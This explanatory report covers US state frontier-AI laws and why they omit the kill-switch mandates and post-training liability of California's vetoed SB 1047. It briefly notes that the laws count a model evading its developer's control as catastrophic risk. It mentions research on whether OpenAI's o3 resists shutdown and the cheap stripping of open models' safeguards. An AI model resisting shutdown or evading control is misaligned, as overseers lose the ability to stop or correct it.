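# Kill-switch requirements and post-training liability in frontier AI law: why they were left out, and the arguments on each side

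## What are kill-switch mandates and post-training liability?

A kill-switch mandate legally requires the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model to be able to shut it down. Post-training liability makes a company that further trains a model built by someone else legally responsible for a catastrophe the changed model causes. SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models, contained both, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. California (SB 53), New York (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315) have since enacted laws on the same class of models. None of these laws requires developers to have a shutdown capability or makes companies that modify a model liable for critical harm, meaning the mass casualties or very large damage the laws aim to prevent.

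Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect at the start of 2026. The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December and, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, signed an amended text on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed with its own law on 6 July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the Illinois statute the third built on one regulatory template. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published in late October, covers the same three states.

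Under the disclosure template, developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and the state can fine the larger ones if they don't. While SB 53 was awaiting signature, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* noted that the bill required only transparency, whereas SB 1047 had required specific controls, including shutdown. A September 2026 California executive order asks experts to consider a shutoff, though CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) notes that the order does not yet require one.

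### How a frontier model is made, and by whom

A frontier AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to turn an input (such as a question) into an output (such as an answer). Training means adjusting the weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model.

A developer first trains a model in one very long run. Software feeds the model an enormous body of text and other data, and repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model predicts that data a little better. Post-training is the training that follows, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of data, to make the model follow instructions, refuse certain requests or get better at a skill such as programming. One method is fine-tuning on selected examples. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives scores, and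 training strengthens whatever led to the high ones. Post-training can continue long after a model's release, and a company that had no part in the first run can do it.

All three statutes apply to frontier models, which they define by the amount of computing used to make them. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) (a copy of the enacted law in an online archive of AI legislation), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use identical terms to set the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second, running continuously at full speed, would take 10^7 seconds, or nearly four months, to reach it. The count covers the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material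 modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model with broad training data. A developer's own post-training therefore counts towards the threshold, but it is less clear how far the wording applies to a company that starts from somebody else's model.

The statutes define deployment as giving an outside party access to a frontier model, whether to use it, alter it, copy it or build it into other software. This covers both hosted and open-weight models. With a hosted model, the weights stay on computers the developer owns or rents, and customers send requests to it. The developer can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for download. Anyone can then run and change them on their own machines, and the developer has no technical control over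 the copies. Developers also use models internally before releasing them, or without ever releasing them. The statutes don't treat this internal use as deployment, but they require large developers to assess its risks.

Suppose one company trains a frontier model, a second fine-tunes it to find security holes in software, and a third builds the result into a product for hospitals. The first is the original developer, the second is the modifier, and the third is the deployer. (Under the statutes' definition, which differs from everyday usage, the original developer "deploys" the model when it makes it available to the other two.) One company often fills all three roles. A modifier may not hold any weights, because some developers offer fine-tuning as a hosted service and keep the altered model on their own servers. The original developer can then cut off the modified model as easily as the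 original, but it can't do so if the modifier downloaded open weights.

### Duties, orders and liability

Arguments about AI safety law often run together three legal tools that work at different times and through different people.

A duty to take precautions applies before anything has gone wrong. The law requires a company to do something or have something in place, and a company that fails to comply is in breach whether or not anyone gets hurt. A kill-switch mandate is a duty of this type. It requires the developer in the example to build and keep a means of stopping the model, but does not specify who decides to use it.

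A shutdown order is a command from a public authority to stop or limit a particular model. A law that creates the power to issue these orders has to settle who may give them, on what evidence, and how the company can contest them. A law could create this power without requiring developers to build a shutdown switch, or require the switch without creating the power. A government might have authority to order a shutdown that the developer has no technical means of carrying out, most obviously when the weights are already on other people's computers. If the law only requires a switch, a developer might have a well-tested one and decline to use it when public officials want it used, and the mandate would not let those officials order its use.

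Liability applies after harm has occurred. Someone who has suffered a loss, or the state, goes to court, which decides whether the defendant must pay. Liability lets the company choose its own precautions and relies on the prospect of paying to make it choose well. The court must also determine what caused the harm, which is harder when the model has been modified. If the hospital product in the example takes down a hospital network, the fault could lie in the original model, the fine-tuning, the deployer's installation, or some combination of these. Post-training liability is a rule about the party that modified the model.

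An enacted law without a kill-switch mandate can still allow a shutdown order, and one without a special liability rule for those who modify a model can still leave them open to ordinary lawsuits.

### What the three laws require

The table sets out the main terms of the statutes. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains, or begins to train, a model above the computing threshold. A "large frontier developer" also exceeds the revenue threshold.

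| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended March 2026 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for large developers | More than $500 million in the preceding calendar year, affiliates included | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Large developers; yearly review | Large developers; yearly review | Large developers, from 1 January 2028; yearly review |
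| Public report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones add risk assessments | Same | Same, with the large developers' summaries in machine-readable form |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having grounds for a reasonable belief, that one has occurred | 72 hours from having grounds for a reasonable belief |
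| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Yearly for large developers, from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, except the framework and audit duties |
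| Harm the law aims at | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | Same | Same |
| Duty to have a shutdown capability | None | None | None |
| Special liability for modifiers | None | None | None |

Under the statutes, a harm counts as a "catastrophic risk" only if it comes about in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. Loss of control is therefore central to all three laws. Developers must report a loss of control that kills or injures someone, but they have no corresponding duty to be able to regain control.

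A partial exception is that each law requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and to comply with what they have written. A developer that includes a shutdown procedure is therefore legally bound to follow it, and in Illinois an outside auditor will check compliance with the framework from 2028. But a developer can choose not to include a shutdown procedure, or can remove one later if it publishes the new framework with a justification within 30 days. Gluck similarly observes in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that both laws refer to assessments of risk but neither explicitly prescribes a specific test.

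None of the statutes lets an official order a model shut down. Each state's attorney general can sue for a civil penalty. Gluck's comparison, which is based on the New York Assembly's bill, also lists injunctive relief (a court order to do or stop doing something) as a remedy under the RAISE Act, but the Senate text of the amendment provides only for the penalty. SB 53 mentions injunctions only to protect employees from retaliation for reporting dangers. New York and Illinois come closest to requiring a licence, because a large developer there may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, not the model's safety. The sanction for operating without one is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees.

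The civil-penalty sections of all three laws cover only large developers. A company with a frontier model and revenue of $500 million or less still has to publish a basic report with each model and notify the state of incidents, but it can't be fined under those sections for failing to. For a large developer, $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and it is a thousandth of the property damage that makes a risk catastrophic. The fines are for failing to publish, report truthfully or follow one's own plan. They apply whether or not a disaster happens, and they don't compensate anyone for one.

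SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems", according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills. Critics of the outcome used harsher terms, and the headline of Winshell (2025), *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, describes the state as trading away "safety and liability provisions". Both descriptions concern new liability. SB 53 preserves the rights and remedies people already had under other law, and the New York and Illinois statutes contain nearly the same clause. An injured person who could have sued a developer or a modifier for negligence before these laws can still do so.

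New York and Illinois add that private parties cannot sue under the statute over a breach of it. New York also preserves a large developer's freedom to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a catastrophe, and someone who modified the model is an obvious candidate. The clause doesn't make that person liable, which depends on the ordinary law of negligence or defective products.

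### The phrase "no post-training liability"

Both omissions were publicly known before any governor had signed one of the three laws. The National Law Review's *New York Advances Frontier AI Bill*, a law-firm article dated 23 June 2025, listed them among the features that set the RAISE Act apart from SB 1047, under the labels "No 'Kill Switch' Requirement" and "No Post-Training Liability". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported the same two points and credited the news site TechCrunch. Both accounts presented the omissions, along with the exclusion of start-ups and universities, as responses to objections to SB 1047.

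The bill they were describing differed from the amended text in other respects. It covered models that had cost more than $100 million in computing to train, and the National Law Review put its maximum penalty at $30 million. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* explained that month that the bill also required developers to hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk. The amended text drops that strong precautionary duty. But the kill switch and liability for modifiers were already absent when the legislature voted, so the negotiations of late 2025 and early 2026 can't explain why they are missing.

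The kill-switch label is clear enough, but "post-training liability" is harder to understand, and both accounts explain it unclearly. Under that label, the National Law Review printed "It does it hold companies that post-train frontier AI models accountable", evidently having lost a negative in editing, so a reader could take it to mean the opposite of what the bill did. ASIS International wrote of companies that "train existing frontier AI models", which could mean companies that further train an existing model or those that originally trained today's models.

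Part of the trouble is that nearly every original developer post-trains its own models, so "companies that post-train" does not pick out modifiers. It helps to go back to the example and ask who would be paying, and for whose changes:

- The modifier might have to pay for harm that results from its own fine-tuning. This is post-training liability in the sense used here, and it is what the 2025 accounts reported as missing from the RAISE Act.
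- The original developer might have to pay for harm that results from the modifier's fine-tuning. A law could impose this without imposing the first, and the policy question is different, because the original developer may not know what the modifier did.
- The original developer might have to pay for harm that results from its own post-training. Here there is no second company to divide responsibility with, and no reason to treat the later training differently from the first run.

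In a fourth reading, "post-training" refers to the time after training ends, so the phrase would mean no liability for anything a model does from then on. None of the three statutes grants released models that immunity.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February as SB 3444, provides that a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" from its frontier model if the developer did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Under this rule, someone injured through a developer's mere carelessness would lose a claim that existing law might allow. SB 315, which Illinois enacted five months later, contains no such shield.

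## What would California's SB 1047 have required?

The California Assembly passed the final text of SB 1047 on 28 August 2024 and the Senate passed it the next day, a month before the veto. Most of its duties would have fallen on the developer of a "covered model". The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined this as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, based on average cloud-computing prices when training began. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but the dollar figure would have changed only with inflation.

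The bill's definition of critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

### Being able to stop the model

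"Full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model and shutting down the model and all its derivatives (roughly, copies or lightly altered versions) wherever the developer controlled them. The bill did not define control, though the term clearly included copies on machines the developer owned or rented and excluded copies that strangers had downloaded. A model installed on a business customer's servers, under a contract that let the developer revoke access, would have been harder to classify.

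Before first training a model, a developer would have needed the capability to shut it down fully, so the duty covered unfinished and unreleased models. The developer would have had to be able to do this "promptly", but the bill set no time limit and required no drills. According to an unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* of the August text, developers could choose their own shutdown method. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and a senior officer of the company would have signed a yearly statement to the Attorney General.

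Developers would also have had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how they would manage their models' risks and under what conditions they would carry out a full shutdown. They would have had to publish the protocol with limited redactions, show the Attorney General the full version on request, and follow it as written, so a developer that ignored its own shutdown conditions would have broken the law. But developers would have chosen those conditions themselves, and a cautious legal department would have had good reason to make them narrow.

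A developer shutting down a model would have had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, for example if a power company or hospital network had come to depend on the model. The clause mentioned particular derivatives as well as the model itself, which suggests that a developer could consider each separately and shut some down before others. It didn't forbid a disruptive shutdown or require anyone's permission for one.

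The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut models down. It defined a cluster as a set of machines on a fast data-centre network with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator would have had to identify the customer, assess whether it intended to train one, and be able to promptly shut down any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control, whether or not they were covered models. This would have provided a second way to stop a model if the developer could not or would not act.

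None of these clauses allowed a state official to order a shutdown directly. The Attorney General would have had to go to court.

### When a modifier became a developer

The bill recognised four kinds of derivative: unmodified copies, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning (for example, by giving them tools or removing their safeguards), copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned up to a limit.

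Under the bill, a fine-tuned model counted as a new covered model if the company modifying it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on computing, at average cloud prices. That company became the new model's developer, with all the original developer's duties, including a shutdown capability that had to be ready before fine-tuning began. According to *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, a further change in August meant that one developer had to do all the fine-tuning that counted towards the threshold, so small modifications by different companies would not add up to a new model.

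At a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, so the operations test was harder to meet than the dollar test. But prices were falling, and thezvi expected 3 × 10^25 operations to cost less than $10 million by 2027, after which the dollar test would decide most cases.

Below the limit, the original developer stayed responsible. Before release, it had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and its protocol had to explain how the tests accounted for later modifications. It had to take reasonable care to install safeguards against critical harm by derivatives and to make their actions traceable. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. Unlike the shutdown duty, these duties also covered copies the developer did not control.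 A company that published its weights could therefore lose the ability to stop a derivative and still be responsible for having released the original model.

Assembly staff doubted that the threshold was in the right place. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 18 June, compared two figures for OpenAI's models. Leaked specifications put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads), while OpenAI reported that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. The original developer would have been responsible for modifications millions of times larger than that, and the analysis questioned whether a developer could guarantee safety across such a range. The committee's remedy was to let a state body revise the threshold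 from 2027 as evidence came in.

### Reasonable care and the Attorney General

Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, means doing what a sensible person would do in the circumstances, given the risks and the burden of avoiding them. A developer could meet this standard and its model could still cause harm. A court judging whether a developer had met it would have considered four factors, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks.

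The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere, and harm that the developer had neither caused nor materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing the model. The original developer would not have been liable merely because someone fine-tuned its model and then used it to cause serious harm.

The Attorney General could have sought:

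- a civil penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and up to 30 per cent for later ones;
- an injunction;
- monetary damages, and punitive damages under existing state law;
- legal fees and any other relief the court thought appropriate.

For a model at the $100 million threshold, the first penalty could have reached $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. Developers would have faced it only if the violation had caused death, injury, or loss of or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) wrongly applied this condition to all lawsuits by the Attorney General. The bill applied it to the penalty but not to injunctions, so a court could have ordered a developer to build a missing shutdown capability before any harm or imminent threat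 arose. Cluster operators would have faced smaller fines, starting at $50,000 and capped at $10 million for related violations.

The bill would have voided any contract term that shifted liability for a violation to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. An original developer therefore could not have used its licence to make small fine-tuners pay for the developer's own lack of care. People who had suffered harm would have kept any claims against the developer or the modifier that they had under other law.

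### Three companies and one model

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^26 operations for about $190 million and publishes the weights. Three companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, download them. At the same price per operation, Ash's $2 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations and Birch's $15 million about 4 × 10^25.

| Company | Status of its model | Who owes the developer's duties | Who must be able to stop it |
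|---|---|---|---|
| Ash fine-tunes for $2 million | Derivative, on the usual reading | Original developer | No developer |
| Birch fine-tunes for $15 million | New covered model | Birch | Birch, for the fine-tuning run and the copies it controls |
| Cedar runs an unaltered copy | Derivative | Original developer | No developer |

The bill places no duties on Ash. If Ash's version helps someone take down a power grid, the Attorney General can act against the original developer only by showing that it failed to take reasonable care, perhaps by never testing whether a cheap fine-tune would remove the safeguards. Ash could still face an ordinary negligence suit. The bill doesn't require anyone to be able to shut down Ash's copy, because the original developer doesn't control it and Ash is not a developer. If Ash had instead bought fine-tuning as a hosted service, the original developer would need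 to be able to shut down the altered model.

The qualification "on the usual reading" is needed because the bill appears to contain a drafting error. Its clause on fine-tuned derivatives listed copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost that "exceeds" $10 million. Under a literal reading, Ash's $2 million version was neither a derivative nor a covered model. Thezvi's guide treated cheap fine-tunes as the original developer's responsibility, which is surely what the drafters meant, and the bill required courts to construe it liberally in line with its purposes. But a defendant could still have argued for the literal reading.

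Birch must have its security measures, shutdown capability and protocol in place before it starts fine-tuning, and later needs audits and incident reports like any other developer. If it publishes its own weights, it does not have to be able to shut down copies that others download. The size of its possible fine is uncertain, because ten per cent of the cost of training "the covered model" might mean $1.5 million if only Birch's own computing counts, or about $20 million if the original training run counts too. The original developer is no longer responsible for Birch's model as a derivative, although it still had to address in its protocol whether someone could use its model to create another covered model in a dangerous way.

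Birch is also close to a gap in the bill. At Birch's prices, 3 × 10^25 operations cost $11.25 million, so if prices fell by slightly more than a tenth, a fine-tune of that size would cost less than $10 million. A fine-tune slightly above the operations threshold would then cost too little to create a new covered model but use too much compute to count as a fine-tuned derivative. Thezvi assigned such cases to the original developer too, but the bill's text did not clearly do so.

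Cedar has no duties for its unaltered copy, and the original developer doesn't need to be able to reach it. But if Cedar or Ash rents enough of a large cluster to train a covered model, the cluster's operator must be able to cut off the machines running its model. No one has that duty if the model runs on Cedar's own hardware or on a small rented server.

### How the text changed during 2024

Senator Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February as the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). It defined full shutdown as stopping a covered model, with all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person", where "person" meant any individual or company. Read literally, this definition would have required a developer to be able to stop copies on strangers' computers, which no publisher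 of open weights could do. The drafters may have had only the developer's computers in mind. Brookings wrote that the versions before June unambiguously required developer control, but the February wording does not support that.

The first version exempted developers from the shutdown duty if they could reasonably exclude the possibility of dangerous capabilities. It had no fine-tuning threshold, so a modified copy remained a derivative however much training someone added. Brookings noted that under the version of 16 May, a company could still alter another's model indefinitely without taking over the liability. Under the March text, a court could order a full shutdown or the deletion of a model and its weights after harm or an imminent threat, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which also used the name "kill switch". The final bill named neither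 remedy, though its broad wording on injunctions and other relief left room for a judge to order a shutdown.

The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) replaced "a person" with the developer of the original model or the operator of a computing cluster. It excluded copies that users had obtained under a standard licence they had not individually negotiated, which is how open-weight models usually reach the public. It also added the $100 million cost test and the first fine-tuning threshold, set at 25 per cent of the computing used to train the original model.

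Later in June the legislature changed the threshold to a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations and rewrote the shutdown definition as a list. The list included derivatives only if they were "controlled by a developer", but it included "a covered model" without that limit. An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so one item seemed to exempt downloaded copies and another to include them. In August the legislature added the same limit to the item on covered models. The August amendments also introduced the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, limited fines to cases of harm or imminent threat, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care". Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had asked for many of these changes.

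### What people got wrong about the bill

The final bill required a developer to be able to stop what it ran itself, but did not require any mechanism inside the weights. The best-known misreading was that developers would have to build a switch into the weights people downloaded. The June analysis for the Assembly committee had already stated that open-source programmers' models "will not contain an immutable kill switch".

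Many critics thought the bill would cover small companies. Brookings reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz described it as applying to fine-tuning regardless of cost. The June text had no dollar floor for fine-tuning, but its threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations was already far beyond most start-ups, and the August text added the floor. Officials couldn't lower the bill's $100 million threshold, but Thezvi described an informal survey in which only about a quarter of people were confident of that.

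The bill never required developers to prove their models safe, though other critics warned that developers would have to do so or go to prison. Even the earlier standard of reasonable assurance expressly did not mean full certainty. Before August, a developer that knowingly lied in a certification could have faced a perjury charge, but an honest mistake was not perjury, and the final bill contained no criminal penalties.

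The claim that the shutdown duty would kill open-source AI was better founded. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made it after the June amendments, when the list still didn't limit covered models to those the developer controlled. Brookings therefore called it ambiguous whether Li had misrepresented the bill. The August wording fixed that problem, but open-weight developers would still have had to take reasonable care before release. Brookings noted that committed individuals could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, and that a jury might therefore find it unreasonable to release a dangerous model. Thezvi, who supported the bill, accepted that it might keep some future open models from being released. The obstacle would have been the duty of care, which covered copies the developer could no longer shut down.

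## Why do the laws that passed leave both out?

The sponsors of the laws that passed left out the kill-switch mandate and post-training liability while drafting, so no vote or amendment explains why. SB 53 never contained either provision, and an early draft of the RAISE Act already lacked the kill switch. The best evidence of the sponsors' reasons is the fight over SB 1047, Newsom's explanation for vetoing it, and a few remarks by the sponsors. Wiener has said why he gave up on liability, but the reasons for leaving out the kill switch mostly have to be inferred.

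### Who opposed SB 1047, and why

The largest developers mostly objected to the bill's whole approach. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024), a commentary from the weeks before the veto, lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and many trade associations among the opponents. They argued that the state should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the development of models, and that the bill would slow innovation and make California and the country less competitive. OpenAI added that national-security risks such as weapons should be left to the federal government. These objections would have applied equally to a bill with no shutdown duty and no fine-tuning threshold.

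The shutdown duty also had critics, who were mainly worried about open models. Fei-Fei Li argued that developers would be unlikely to build on a model that might be switched off, and that academic and public-sector research would suffer most. Zoe Lofgren, a senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, made a similar argument in a letter to Newsom. According to *California's AI Act Vetoed*, an opinion column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, Lofgren thought the requirement might sound reasonable in theory but would undermine the ecosystems around open models. She also considered the science of AI safety too immature to support such technical requirements.

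Fine-tuning drew less attention. Kohler reports that Wiener presented the $10 million threshold as a response to the open-source community, which suggests its members had worried the bill would cover cheap modifications. Neither Kohler nor the magazine column mentions anyone who objected specifically to treating a company as a developer once it had spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning.

### What Newsom wrote

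In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill chose which models to cover by their cost and computing power, ignoring whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also wanted regulation to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities.

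He didn't reject binding rules in principle. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, and he called for safety protocols and "severe consequences for bad actors".

A commentary in the National Law Review describes the RAISE Act as avoiding the controversial provisions "that sank California's effort", and gives the kill switch as an example. Newsom may have disliked the kill switch, but his veto message does not mention shutdown, fine-tuning or open models.

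The message was also a poor guide to what Newsom would sign. SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a revenue test, so its heaviest duties depend on size even more than SB 1047's did. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained about this in September 2025, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer of an influential model, but Newsom still signed the bill. The two bills differed mainly in what developers had to do, which suggests that the duties had troubled him more than which developers were covered. But SB 53 also drew on an expert report he had commissioned, which partly met his complaint about evidence.

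Wiener got little help in working out what Newsom would accept. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a press release from his office, he complained that Newsom's veto message criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He added that he would have welcomed this input while the bill could still be changed.

### The expert report

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Li; Jennifer Chayes, a computer scientist at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li and Chayes had both opposed SB 1047.

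The group published its final report on 17 June 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) quoted its argument for disclosure at length in a July analysis of SB 53. The report argued that developers know more than anyone else about what their models can do and how they might fail. The tobacco industry had similar private knowledge about smoking and concealed it. If developers have to publish their risk assessments and report incidents, officials and outside researchers can see which dangers are real, and later rules can be based on better evidence. Publication might also push companies to compete on safety, because anyone could see which ones were falling behind.

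The group did not think disclosure was enough by itself. Developers can only disclose what they know, and the group argued that they don't fully understand their own technology. It therefore recommended independent third-party assessment and legal protection for whistleblowers.

In the passages that the committee's staff quoted, the group argues for disclosure and outside scrutiny, but not against shutdown duties or liability. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, a news article from September 2025, said that the report contained no serious discussion of legal liability. The quoted passages come closest with a comment that verified compliance with good practice could reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits. Wiener could draw on much of the report for a transparency bill, but he could find very little in it to support reviving the liability rules of SB 1047.

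### How SB 53 was drafted and then narrowed

Wiener introduced SB 53 before the report was ready. He said on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast on AI law, that he had begun with the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). He waited for the experts' recommendations before adding anything else. According to KQED, he said early on that the bill might include some or all of them.

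He described SB 1047 as a law that exposed companies to liability if they skipped safety testing and something bad happened. "That didn't fly", he said, and so SB 53 became a transparency law. He was describing a political defeat, and he gave no sign of having changed his mind about the merits. He did not explain why SB 53 had no kill-switch requirement. He mentioned that requirement only as one of the SB 1047 provisions he had amended after complaints, particularly from open-source developers.

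Shutdown capability came up again briefly in July 2025, when the Assembly committee proposed, and Wiener accepted, an amendment requiring large developers to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of their models that they owned and controlled. Staff stressed that this was "a disclosure requirement only". The amendment did not cover open-weight models that a developer no longer controlled.

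By the time the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) analysed the bill again on 11 September, amendments had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". The summary of the bill's requirements still included the general duty to describe incident response, but no longer included the shutdown disclosure. Staff did not list its removal separately, though it would fit under the item "simplifying disclosure requirements".

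| | SB 53 after the committee's July amendments | SB 53 in early September |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Disclose whether the developer can shut down copies it owns and controls | No specific disclosure |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
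| Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Published | Confidential summary to the Office of Emergency Services |

Some of the changes were stricter on developers. The July text placed no duties on a company with a frontier model and revenue of $100 million or less, but the September text required every frontier developer to publish a basic report and notify the state of critical incidents.

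Companies had lobbied hard over the summer. Transformer reports that on 11 August OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state requirements if they signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Two new super PACs (political funds that can spend unlimited sums on elections) also launched in August. Meta set up one, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman backed the other, Leading the Future. SB 53 did not require a kill switch, and by then the industry was complaining about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws.

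Anthropic supported SB 53 and, in a letter to the committee, praised it for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. A kill-switch mandate fits that description well, although the letter does not mention one.

### New York took a different route

Assembly member Alex Bores was working on a New York bill by January 2025, five months before California's experts finished. MIT Technology Review's *A New York legislator wants to pick up the pieces* (2025) reported that his unpublished draft was meant to revive some ideas from SB 1047. Government Technology noted that the draft did not require developers to be able to halt a model. Some critics of SB 1047 had said such a requirement would harm open-source models, and the magazine wrote that Bores's bill "avoids the fight entirely".

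That explanation is the reporter's, and so is the one implied in the best-known account of the finished bill, TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. In that article, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who had worked on both bills, explained that the RAISE Act was designed to address criticisms of earlier AI safety bills. In the next sentence, the reporter notes that the bill has no kill switch requirement and no liability for companies that post-train frontier models, but Calvin did not give either omission as an example. The connection is plausible, but the later accounts that credit TechCrunch add no independent evidence for it.

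Bores took the problem of shutdown seriously, even though he sponsored a bill with no shutdown duty. In *Frontier Model Safety*, a 2025 talk, he argued for regulation by citing an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, on whether OpenAI's o3 model would resist being shut down. He also cited California's experts on the limited time available for setting policy. One possible explanation for the missing duty is that he saw the bill as a minimum standard for safety practices, which is how *The RAISE Act*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him, introduces it.

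The bill that passed on 12 June 2025 was still stricter than SB 53 in banning developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Tech Brew (2025) reported in November that the ban remained, and that venture capital firms and technology groups were lobbying against the bill while Governor Hochul considered it. On 17 November the leaders of Leading the Future announced plans to spend millions of dollars against Bores's campaign for Congress. In a statement to CNBC (*Here's what's in the RAISE Act*, 2025), they called the bill an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws". In December, shortly before Hochul signed the bill, President Trump issued an executive order discouraging state regulation of AI.

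The changes Hochul negotiated with lawmakers removed the ban. It is not clear who asked for this, because New York governors usually settle such amendments with the sponsors in private. The best evidence is the amended text, which follows SB 53 closely. The simplest explanation is that the negotiators replaced much of New York's text with California's, which had no ban on release. They also cut the maximum fines.

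Illinois adopted the same template in 2026 but added the yearly audits that California had dropped. So its legislators were willing to go beyond California's text, but they still did not add a shutdown duty.

### How well the explanations fit

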